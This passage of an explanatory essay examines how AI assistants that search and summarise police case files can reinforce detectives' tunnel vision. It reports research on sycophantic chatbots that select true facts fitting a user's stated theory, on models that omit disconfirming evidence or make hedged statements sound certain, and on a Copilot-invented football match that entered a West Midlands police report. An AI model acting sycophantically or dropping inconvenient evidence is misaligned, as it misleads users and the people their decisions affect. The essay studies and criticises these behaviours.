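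The newest test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), also counts omissions. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at the testing company Vals AI had practising lawyers write 413 questions and list the points that a correct answer must contain, about nine per question. An answer passed only if it contained every point and its citations were valid. The thirteen models tested could search the web and case law before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 85.4% of the available marks but passing on only 42.9% of the questions. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers lacked at least one of the most important points, whereas only 4.3% contained every point and failed because of a bad citation. The models date from February to June 2026, so later ones may do better, but the gap between Opus 4.8's two scores shows that an answer can earn most of the marks and still leave out a required point. More searching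 didn't reliably help. Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns, while a model that took almost 100 per question passed on 15.5%.

### What summaries leave out

There seems to be no published count of what AI summaries omit from criminal files. Hospital records are the closest substitute, since they are also long, repetitive and written by many people. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. They liked the summaries overall but reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger count by Asgari and colleagues, which covered 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

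Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, looked for omissions more actively. They trained software on thousands of doctors' summaries to predict which sentences in a record a doctor would consider worth including. For each summary by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the software then listed the ten omitted sentences it ranked as most important. At least one of two clinicians considered an average of 5.6 of the ten to be meaningful omissions. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary, or lower, because one clinician's agreement was enough to count an omission.

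This method would be risky in a police force because it trains software to include the kinds of information that past authors included. If detectives' old summaries left out evidence in the suspect's favour, the software would learn to leave out such evidence too.

Human summarizers also omit important information. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found that raters preferred the AI's summary of simulated records to the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI's had not omitted important information. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) has an example closer to police work, from a collection of witness interviews summarized by human annotators. A witness describes a delivery boy who gets a message asking for help, goes back inside, finds a dead man in a bathtub and hears a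 woman threaten to kill him. The three summaries printed with the interview mention the message, a $400 tip and the woman's red blouse, but neither the body nor the threat. They are shorter than the collection's average, so they may be abridged. But researchers use such summaries as the standard for judging AI, and a system that reproduced these three would receive a perfect score.

A second model could check the first one's summary, but models are poor at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and two versions of the doctor's note, one with a planted error, and had them score each version separately. The models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, compared with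 50% for guessing.

According to the researchers, the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. This weakens the case for Truleo's suggestion that police ask "what am I missing?". The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the two versions of this method caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and both did poorly when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead proposes changing one fact in the source and measuring whether that makes the summary a less likely output. If it doesn't, the summary probably left that fact out.

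### Would reading the whole file solve the problem?

If the model reads the whole file at once, there is no search step that could miss the toll record. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a study of question answering on long documents, reports that earlier comparisons show whole-document reading is generally more accurate than retrieval but costs much more. A 2025 review, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, favours whole-document reading when the evidence is spread across many documents, and retrieval when the evidence is sparse and the search is accurate. It also warns that long inputs bring in more irrelevant material and that models handle them less well in practice than in controlled tests. The toll record is sparse evidence, but a leading query makes the search inaccurate, so whole-file reading may be the better choice for a detective who already has a suspect.

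But most of these comparisons test whether a model can answer a question, and the question tells the model what to look for. A request for a summary leaves the model to decide what matters. The share of disconfirming evidence that reaches the detective is therefore the product of two shares:

share in the summary = share the model receives × share of those items it includes

Suppose the detective asks the neutral question about the fire's cause. The search finds two of the four notes in Hale's favour, and the model includes one of them in its summary, so she sees 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the disconfirming evidence. If the model is given the whole file instead, it has all four notes. But if the summary still has room for only one, she again sees 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 of that evidence.

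The second share can be low even when the model doesn't have to search for anything. AI medical scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, can read the entire transcript, yet omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite. The hospital records in Lin and colleagues' study averaged about 580 sentences, well within what Gemini can read at once, so a failed search probably doesn't explain the omissions in that study either.

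The remedy depends on which of the two shares is low. If the assistant keeps a log of the passages it retrieved, the detective can check it for the toll record. If the record isn't there, she needs more or broader searches. If the model read the whole file, she can ask it directly where the car was at midnight. A correct answer would show that the model can use the record but left it out of the summary, so she needs to change what she asks the summary to include.

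Whole-file reading also does nothing to correct a leading query, because a request for the evidence against Hale still excludes the toll record.

### Details that disappear most easily

Expressions of doubt are among the easiest details to lose. Suppose the neighbour's full statement was "I think it was his car, but it was getting dark". The summary's "a neighbour saw his car" links to the correct source but sounds much more certain than the witness was. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rephrase single sentences from radiology reports and scientific papers. The rewording changed how certain the sentence sounded in 12.5% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan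 showed, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

The effect can build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which is a concern when a witness statement passes through several reports. Instructions to preserve the level of certainty reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. These figures come from another model's judgements, and the human raters who checked them often disagreed with each other about which sentence sounded more certain.

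Summaries may be especially likely to drop spoken expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost mainly conversational hedges, while formal ones survived better. A summary might therefore keep an expert's "consistent with" but drop a neighbour's "I think". Summaries can also alter statements of degree. In Kahl and colleagues' study, one chart summary changed a heart condition from "moderate" to "severe".

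Times are just as important in a criminal file, and a summary can blur them without stating anything false. "That evening" could mean eight o'clock or eleven. Hale could have been at the gate at eight and still been sixty miles away for the fire, but perhaps not if he was there at eleven. Experts who reviewed AI answers about research papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found timelines with required events missing. They worried, among other things, that readers who didn't know the paper would have no way to notice.

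A summary that settles on one version of an account can leave out earlier ones. In the Morin case, a summary that gave only the family's revised time would still have been correctly cited. Models seem to have difficulty with conflicting sources. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, they passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to combine or reconcile several authorities, against 29.9% of the others, and the length of the marking list did not explain the difference. Conflicts can also be left out because of what the user requests. One police use that Calder and colleagues consider is picking out passages in which witnesses corroborate each other. An assistant that did this perfectly would leave out every point on which the witnesses disagreed.

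Summaries can leave out negative test results because they look like nothing to report. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that normal findings were among the details most often missing from AI notes, even otherwise thorough ones. A model can also reverse a result. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer found that GPT-4 had reported a negative examination as positive.

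A doctor can often do without a list of normal findings, but a detective can't assume that negative results are safe to leave out. If whoever set the fire splashed petrol about, traces would probably have reached their clothes, so a laboratory report of no petrol on Hale's clothes is evidence in his favour. Eerland and Rassin's experiment suggested that people may give such results too little weight even when they see them. If a summary leaves out the laboratory report, the detective can't weigh it at all.

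## How confirming answers raise confidence without adding knowledge

If the detective reads only the four notes against Hale, she will become surer that he set the fire. Bayes' rule, the formula used earlier for Hale's alibi, shows by how much. She multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if he set the fire divided by its probability if he did not.

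Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 4 that Hale is guilty, a probability of 20%. Each note pointing toward him has a likelihood ratio of 2, each note pointing away has a ratio of 1/2, and the neutral notes have no effect. Suppose also that, given Hale's guilt or innocence, no note makes another more or less likely.

| What she reads | Calculation | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
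| The whole file | 1/4 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁴ | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Results for "Evidence that Hale set the fire" | 1/4 × 2⁴ | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Results for "What could have caused the fire?" | 1/4 × 2² × (1/2)² | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The leading query raises her confidence to 80%, but the whole file supports only 33%. Her arithmetic is right and all four notes are genuine, but her mistake is to treat them as representative of the file after asking for only one side of it. The open question also produces a wrong figure, though a much closer one.

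These ratios are invented, and real evidence is seldom independent. Hale's dismissal and his remark that the place deserved to burn may both reflect the same grudge. If she counts them as a single note with a ratio of 2, the leading query gives 67% and the whole file gives 20%, so the gap is as wide as before. Rephrasing the same question could make things worse. If the assistant returned the same four notes and she counted them again, her odds would rise from 4:1 to 64:1, a probability of more than 98%.

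### Evidence drawn from the user's own theory

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton describe sycophancy as a sampling problem. A truthful source draws its examples from p(d | true process), the probability of seeing data d given how the world really works. A sycophantic source draws them from p(d | h*), the probability of seeing d if the user's theory h* were true. If the user doesn't know this, she treats the examples as evidence about the world.

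Their proof that such examples teach a group of users nothing, on average, has five steps:

1. A user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible theory h a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks one theory, h*, with that probability and tells the assistant.
2. The assistant replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁, drawn from p(d | h*).
3. Across many such users, the probability that d₁ appears is p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀), added up over every theory that a user might name.
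4. Each user applies Bayes' rule. Her new belief in a theory h is p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), divided by the probability that she gave to d₁ before she saw it. That divisor is the same sum as in step 3.
5. To find the average new belief, multiply the result of step 4 by the probability in step 3 and add up over every possible d₁. The two identical sums cancel. What remains adds up to p(h | d₀), the belief that users started with.

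Suppose 300 detectives each think there is a 20% chance that Hale is guilty. Sixty of them name Hale to the assistant, and 240 name somebody else. A new note points toward Hale two times in three if he is guilty and one time in three if he isn't. A sycophantic assistant gives incriminating notes about Hale to 40 of the 60 detectives who named him and to 80 of the other 240. Those 120 detectives raise their estimates to 33%, and the remaining 180 lower theirs to 11%. The average is still 20%, whether or not Hale is guilty. A truthful source would have moved the average to about 26% if he was guilty and 18.5% if he was innocent.

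Individual detectives' confidence does change, however. One who keeps naming Hale gets about two notes against him for every note in his favour. After 12 notes she is 80% confident that he did it, and after 24 she is more than 98% confident. If all 300 detectives stick with the theory they first named, about 60 will end up nearly certain that Hale did it and 240 nearly certain that he didn't, so their average confidence in his guilt will still be 20%.

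The result depends on people naming theories in proportion to their beliefs, but detectives on the same case may all name the same suspect. If all 300 named Hale, one note each would raise their average belief in his guilt to about 26%, whether or not he was guilty. If he was innocent, that average would be further from the truth than it was before the notes.

### A game with three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a game the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. All three numbers had to be even, but a player might easily guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Players stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right on a scale from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The game lasted three rounds,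 so players saw only two new sequences.

The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups. In four of them, the results were:

| Which sequences the chatbot showed | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that broke the player's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
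| Whatever the model chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth group, the chatbot praised players' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule.

The default model did about as badly as the one told to confirm players' guesses. Random examples produced a discovery rate 23.6 percentage points higher than the default, far more than chance would explain. The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker. The disconfirming group's discovery rate was only 5.7 points higher than the confirming group's, and the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps a sequence chosen to contradict one guess leaves the player's other assumptions intact. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps. A random sequence can contradict several assumptions at once. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

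The effect on confidence was much clearer. Among players who never found the rule, those who saw confirming sequences became 10.5 points more confident, while those who saw disconfirming ones became 15.8 points less confident. The drop in the random group's confidence was mostly good, since most players had the wrong answer. But about 70% of that group failed to find the rule, so many of them learned only that they didn't know it.

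Uneven dropout complicates the comparison. In the random group, 16.1% of players never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and confused players may have been the most likely to leave. Dropout probably doesn't explain the difference in discovery. Even if the same share of the random group had also left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, about 25% would still have found the rule.

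The result is harder to apply to a criminal case. The game was abstract and nothing was at stake. Every random sequence was also an example of the hidden rule, whereas a random page from a 2,000-page case file usually has no bearing on who committed the crime. To copy the random condition, an assistant would have to choose relevant evidence without regard to the detective's theory.

### When it makes sense to look for what you expect

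A detective can still look for evidence against her suspect. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", in which people check the cases where they expect to find something. Those are often also the cases most likely to prove them wrong.

Suppose one of 1,000 people in a town set the fire, and the detective thinks it was Hale. If she is wrong, a thorough investigation of Hale will show it. Investigating one of the other 999 people at random would find the real arsonist only once in 999 attempts. Klayman and Ha give a general formula for a theory that picks out about as many cases as there really are:

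chance that a positive test refutes the theory ≈ chance that a negative test does × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of all cases that have the property in question, such as the share of townspeople who set the fire. When p is below one half, positive tests are more likely to reveal the error. When p is 1/1,000, they are 999 times as likely to do so.

The strategy fails when the expected result would appear even if the theory were false. In Wason's original game the rule was "increasing numbers", so every sequence that increased by 2 fitted it. A player who tested only such sequences could never discover that "increase by 2" was the wrong rule. Much of the evidence about Hale has the same weakness. He used to run the warehouse, so the file would probably contain his payroll record, complaints about his dismissal and sightings of him nearby whether or not he burned it down. Asking where his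 car was when the fire started is also a positive test, but the answer could clear him.

Klayman and Ha discuss the same rule that Batista and Griffiths later used, "three even numbers". A player who guessed "increases by 2" and could propose sequences might try 1-3-5, and the answer "no" would show that the guess was wrong. Players in the 2026 experiment couldn't do this because the confirming chatbot supplied every sequence, and all of them fitted both the rule and the player's guess.

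A retrieval assistant may cause a similar problem. In Wason's game, the experimenter answered yes or no to each proposal. Similarity search has no equivalent of a no, because it always returns the closest passages, even when none of them is evidence for the claim. A detective who asks for evidence against Hale will therefore get something to read, and she may take it as confirmation.

In a 1980 experiment described by Klayman and Ha, Tweney and colleagues made the game's rule much easier to find by calling sequences that fitted it "DAX" and all others "MED". Players then treated these as two separate rules and looked for examples of each. Positive testing became more useful because players also applied it to a rival theory. O'Brien's readers remained biased after naming two more suspects, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach in a criminal case.

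### True facts can still mislead

A retrieval assistant answers a detective's questions from real documents. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation, with no human participants, to test whether a user who asks a chatbot enough questions will reach the truth when its answers are factual. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each answer to a yes-or-no question and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot sees two relevant facts that the user can't see, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion the user has just stated.

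In the simulation, each fact has a 40% chance of being misleading. If the user states the wrong opinion, a chatbot that must tell the truth can still support her whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 64%. With five facts to choose from, the probability would be 92%, and a police file contains far more than five.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. This happened less often when the chatbot was restricted to true facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

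Warning the user also helped without solving the problem. In another version, a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much to trust it went wrong less often. But a chatbot that selected true facts misled this user more often than one that could make facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The researchers compare this to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

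A hundred rounds is a long conversation, and nobody updates beliefs as perfectly as the simulated user. The simulation is most useful as evidence against the claim that citations and a short training course will protect detectives, because even a perfectly rational user with both protections sometimes reached the wrong conclusion.

### What happens to people who talk to agreeable models

Results from experiments with real people are more mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most worrying of these studies. It had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Participants first stated their views on matters such as gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and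 more certain, yet people considered that chatbot unbiased. A disagreeable chatbot made views less extreme and less certain.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of flattery and one-sided facts. They found that one-sided facts hardened people's views, while flattery made the conversations more enjoyable. A police assistant with a dry, professional tone could therefore still make a detective more certain by presenting one-sided facts.

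Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes a live test in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, and in a criminal case that person might be the suspect.

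Neither result shows that an ordinary assistant makes people more biased than they would be without one. Cheng's team compared two AIs with each other. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje's team found no effect from standard models not instructed to be sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence against the fear that sycophantic advice entrenches people's views. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with an AI. The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result,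 82.3% expected the opposite. A version told to be more sycophantic reduced this convergence, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

The likely reason is that the AI's answers still included points people hadn't considered. With 163 supporting arguments for every 100 opposing ones, about 38% of the arguments went against the user. Choices converged more when that share was higher. After the leading query about Hale, the detective would have no opposing evidence to learn from. She also has a suspect and perhaps an arrest to defend, while these participants had only a leaning.

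Participants became more confident after talking to the AI. On tasks with a right answer they also became slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified. A rise in confidence alone therefore doesn't show that an assistant has misled anyone, and a useful test has to measure accuracy too.

In a smaller study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. But people who talked to a version told to put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary model, and they found it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy. This somewhat supports the concern that police buyers will favour agreeable tools.

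Research on police use of language models doesn't always measure how the models affect their users. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026), for example, put 75 questions to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and had police experts and a language model rate the answers against reference answers from official Korean police manuals. It didn't measure whether the answers changed what an officer believed.

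### Ranked fingerprint matches

Fingerprint examiners have worked with ranked computer results for decades, so their work provides evidence from a setting much closer to an investigation. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a print from a crime scene with a database and lists the most similar candidates, usually with the best match first. An examiner then decides whether any candidate is the source of the print.

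Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted 3,680 altered fingerprint lists, containing 55,200 comparisons in total, into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers moved to different positions. Its position affected examiners' decisions, especially when they spent less time on a comparison. They were more likely to pick a wrong print near the top of the list, even when the right one appeared lower down. The system's similarity scores had no such effect.

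The experiment is unusually realistic because the examiners were doing their ordinary work. It suggests that a ranking can affect experts even when they are supposed to judge each item for themselves. But choosing between fingerprints differs from reading passages about a suspect, and a detective may have good reason to read the most relevant passage first. The danger is greater if she stops after the first few results or mistakes a high rank for strong evidence, when it means only that the passage's wording resembles her question.

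### Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to other countries. *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes what the FBI did next. An examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on the print and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, was fourth on one list of 20 candidates. Green decided that Mayfield's print matched and, as was normal practice, stopped comparing the other candidates.

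A second examiner confirmed the match. Two more colleagues looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had enough time to study them properly. The FBI began watching Mayfield around the clock. It learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, but found no evidence that he had recently traveled abroad.

Spanish police questioned the match in April, but the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, the Spanish police identified the print as that of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Mayfield went free the next day, and the FBI apologised.

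The clearest sign of bias is that Green changed his earlier markings after he saw Mayfield's print. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that he changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had first marked, making the crime-scene print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's print showed that Green had originally been right about four of those five. Green also marked five new similarities that matched nothing on Daoud's finger, raising his total from 10 to 15. Each apparent similarity made the match seem stronger, although some of them came from Mayfield's print. The reasoning was circular, much like that of a user who learns from examples drawn from her own theory.

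The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (OIG) emphasized how similar Mayfield's and Daoud's prints were. As many as ten features roughly corresponded, which was extremely unusual. The OIG ruled out excessive faith in the technology, and the ranking was not to blame, since Mayfield was fourth on the list. But the OIG noted that a search of a huge database is "designed to find those prints most likely to ...". If only one person in ten million had a print similar enough to Daoud's to cause a mistake, a database of 47 million would contain about five of them. A fingerprint expert told the OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one began with a computer search. We can't turn this into an error rate without knowing how many correct identifications began the same way.

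A long case file also contains coincidences, and a search for links to Hale will return those that involve him. If the detective had suspected the warehouse's owner instead, the search would probably have started with the insurance the owner doubled two weeks before the fire.

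## How AI answers enter the police record

A detective who believes an assistant's answer may copy it into a report. Her supervisor, a prosecutor or a court will then read it as something the police found out, often without knowing that a model wrote it. In the West Midlands, a football match that never took place entered a police report this way, and the chief constable then gave Parliament two wrong explanations of where it had come from. The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that can search the web, rather than a product for searching case files. The report supported a decision about public order, not a prosecution.

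### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and the city council's Safety Advisory Group had to consider whether the Israeli club's fans should attend. West Midlands Police at first planned for them to come. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the cross-party Home Affairs Committee of MPs, the force changed its mind mainly because of what it believed had happened when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

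The force discussed Amsterdam with Dutch commanders in a video meeting on 1 October. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the officer who attended later said that he had made notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, reviewed the case for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. His letter and the committee's report give this sequence of events:

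- On 7 October the silver commander, who was responsible for tactics, briefed the advisory group in person. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in what the commander said.
- On 8 October the gold commander, who was in overall charge, recommended that the group review the attendance of away fans.
- On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale".
- On 10 October the gold commander replied with a letter that contained false claims about Amsterdam. The committee says that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search.
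- On 16 October officers briefed the group again, without repeating the letter's errors, and the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.
- On 24 October, after heavy public criticism, the group reconsidered its advice with the help of a longer written report from the police. This repeated errors from the letter and added new ones.

One of the new errors was the statement that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Cooke lists seven more inaccuracies in the report, all about Amsterdam. Five of them are easy to compare with what his inspectors found:

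| What the police report said | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mentioned an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
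| Maccabi fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven errors made the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to favour the fans, the chance of all seven going against them would have been 1 in 128. That isn't a proper test, because the errors may share a source and Cooke lists only some of those he found. Still, careless note-taking alone should have produced a few mistakes in the fans' favour. The claim about the river reversed who had attacked whom, although the force had already reviewed official Dutch reports that gave the correct account.

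Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the content and strength of the force's assessments. He also found that some of the material in the 24 October report had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, whose job included checking it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. He found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent. He said these preliminary views might change as more information arrived.

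The police also left out evidence. In early September they had received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. The committee found that the force's presentations to the advisory group still focused on the danger from Maccabi's fans and said much less about the danger to them. Nobody has linked this omission to AI.

### How the source of the claim disappeared

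On 1 December 2025, Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January 2026, he told them that his force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later, he wrote that it had come from Copilot. By then, Cooke had interviewed someone else at the force, who called the match "an AI hallucination".

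The Home Affairs Committee accepts that Guildford didn't intentionally mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticises his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after MPs had asked him specifically about AI. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell senior officers about it. Guildford has since retired.

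If the report had noted that the match came from Copilot, someone might have checked it. Without that note, the match looked like any other police information. Errors also spread from the report to other audiences. An officer told Cooke that the force had based its main messages to the media on the report.

The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), opened an investigation in January. In an August update, the IOPC (2026) said that Guildford, a member of staff and a senior officer may have committed gross misconduct. It is also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The member of staff allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the 24 October report. At the time of the update, the IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a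 case to answer.

### What part Copilot played

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the advisory group gave its advice eight days before it considered the report. The IOPC says the report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but that can only be true of the group's decision to stand by its advice.

The AI-sourced claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss as an influence on the ban, because the police had put some of them in writing beforehand. The officers who spoke on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when deciding what to recommend. The force also had real reasons for concern. The Dutch police confirm saying they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they told the committee this was because of clashes involving both fans and locals.

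Neither Cooke nor the committee says when the force first used Copilot to ask about Amsterdam. An answer obtained before 8 October may have helped to form the force's view, but one obtained after the chair asked for a clearer rationale could only have helped to defend a recommendation the force had already made. O'Brien's experiments on people preparing to persuade others suggest that a request for reasons can itself encourage one-sided evidence. The committee thinks this happened here. In its view, the advisory group should have challenged the police but instead gave them a chance to "further harden their evidence".

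The published accounts also omit the prompts, so they can't show whether Copilot was sycophantic. If someone asked, "When did Maccabi Tel Aviv last play in the UK?" and Copilot replied with the West Ham match, that was an ordinary hallucination, since the question revealed no belief for the model to agree with. But if the prompt was a leading one, such as "What trouble did Maccabi fans cause when they last played in the UK?", the model could have invented a match to fit it. Either prompt could have led to the same sentence in the police report. Cooke's finding of confirmation bias is about the police and doesn't show that Copilot's answer was biased.

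TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes an AI-written police report in Utah which said that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background, and a human caught the mistake before anyone submitted the report. The West Ham match was also false, but nobody checked it, perhaps because it was plausible and fitted easily into a report on the risks of a visit by Maccabi. Poor procedure is another possible reason, because material that bypasses the intelligence staff can go unchecked whether or not it suits the police.

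### Allegations in Derbyshire

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced that it was investigating an officer on suspicion of perverting the course of justice in criminal cases. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), the officer allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The force removed the officer from frontline duties but had made no arrests, and it did not describe the suspected misconduct in detail.

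In August, Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that a detective was under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork intended to influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions were under review. The Crown Prosecution Service had already said it was "engaging with" defence teams and courts, according to The Independent's *Police officer investigated over use of AI to 'create evidence'* (2026).

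The public allegations don't make clear whether "evidential material" means an invented statement or a chatbot's summary of genuine evidence. Inventing a statement would be dishonest whatever software the officer used. A summary could mislead a prosecutor even if every sentence in it were true, if it left out evidence that favoured the suspect.

In another inquiry, the IOPC is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective's use of Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026. TechSpot reports that the detective allegedly used it to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but had barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. The detective allegedly entered such data too. The IOPC has served a notice of gross misconduct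 but has made no finding.

The alleged use of AI to justify decisions bears most directly on tunnel vision. Detectives in major cases log their decisions and reasons so that a reviewer can later see why they pursued one suspect and dropped another. If a detective asks a chatbot to justify arresting Hale for the warehouse fire, the chatbot may produce better reasons than the detective had at the time. A reviewer would then see a careful argument for an arrest that may have been based only on a hunch. The log would also be less useful to researchers such as Dando and Ormerod, who study how detectives reason.

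By August, forces in England and Wales had received instructions to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* says the instructions followed concerns that inaccurate AI-generated content could compromise legal proceedings.

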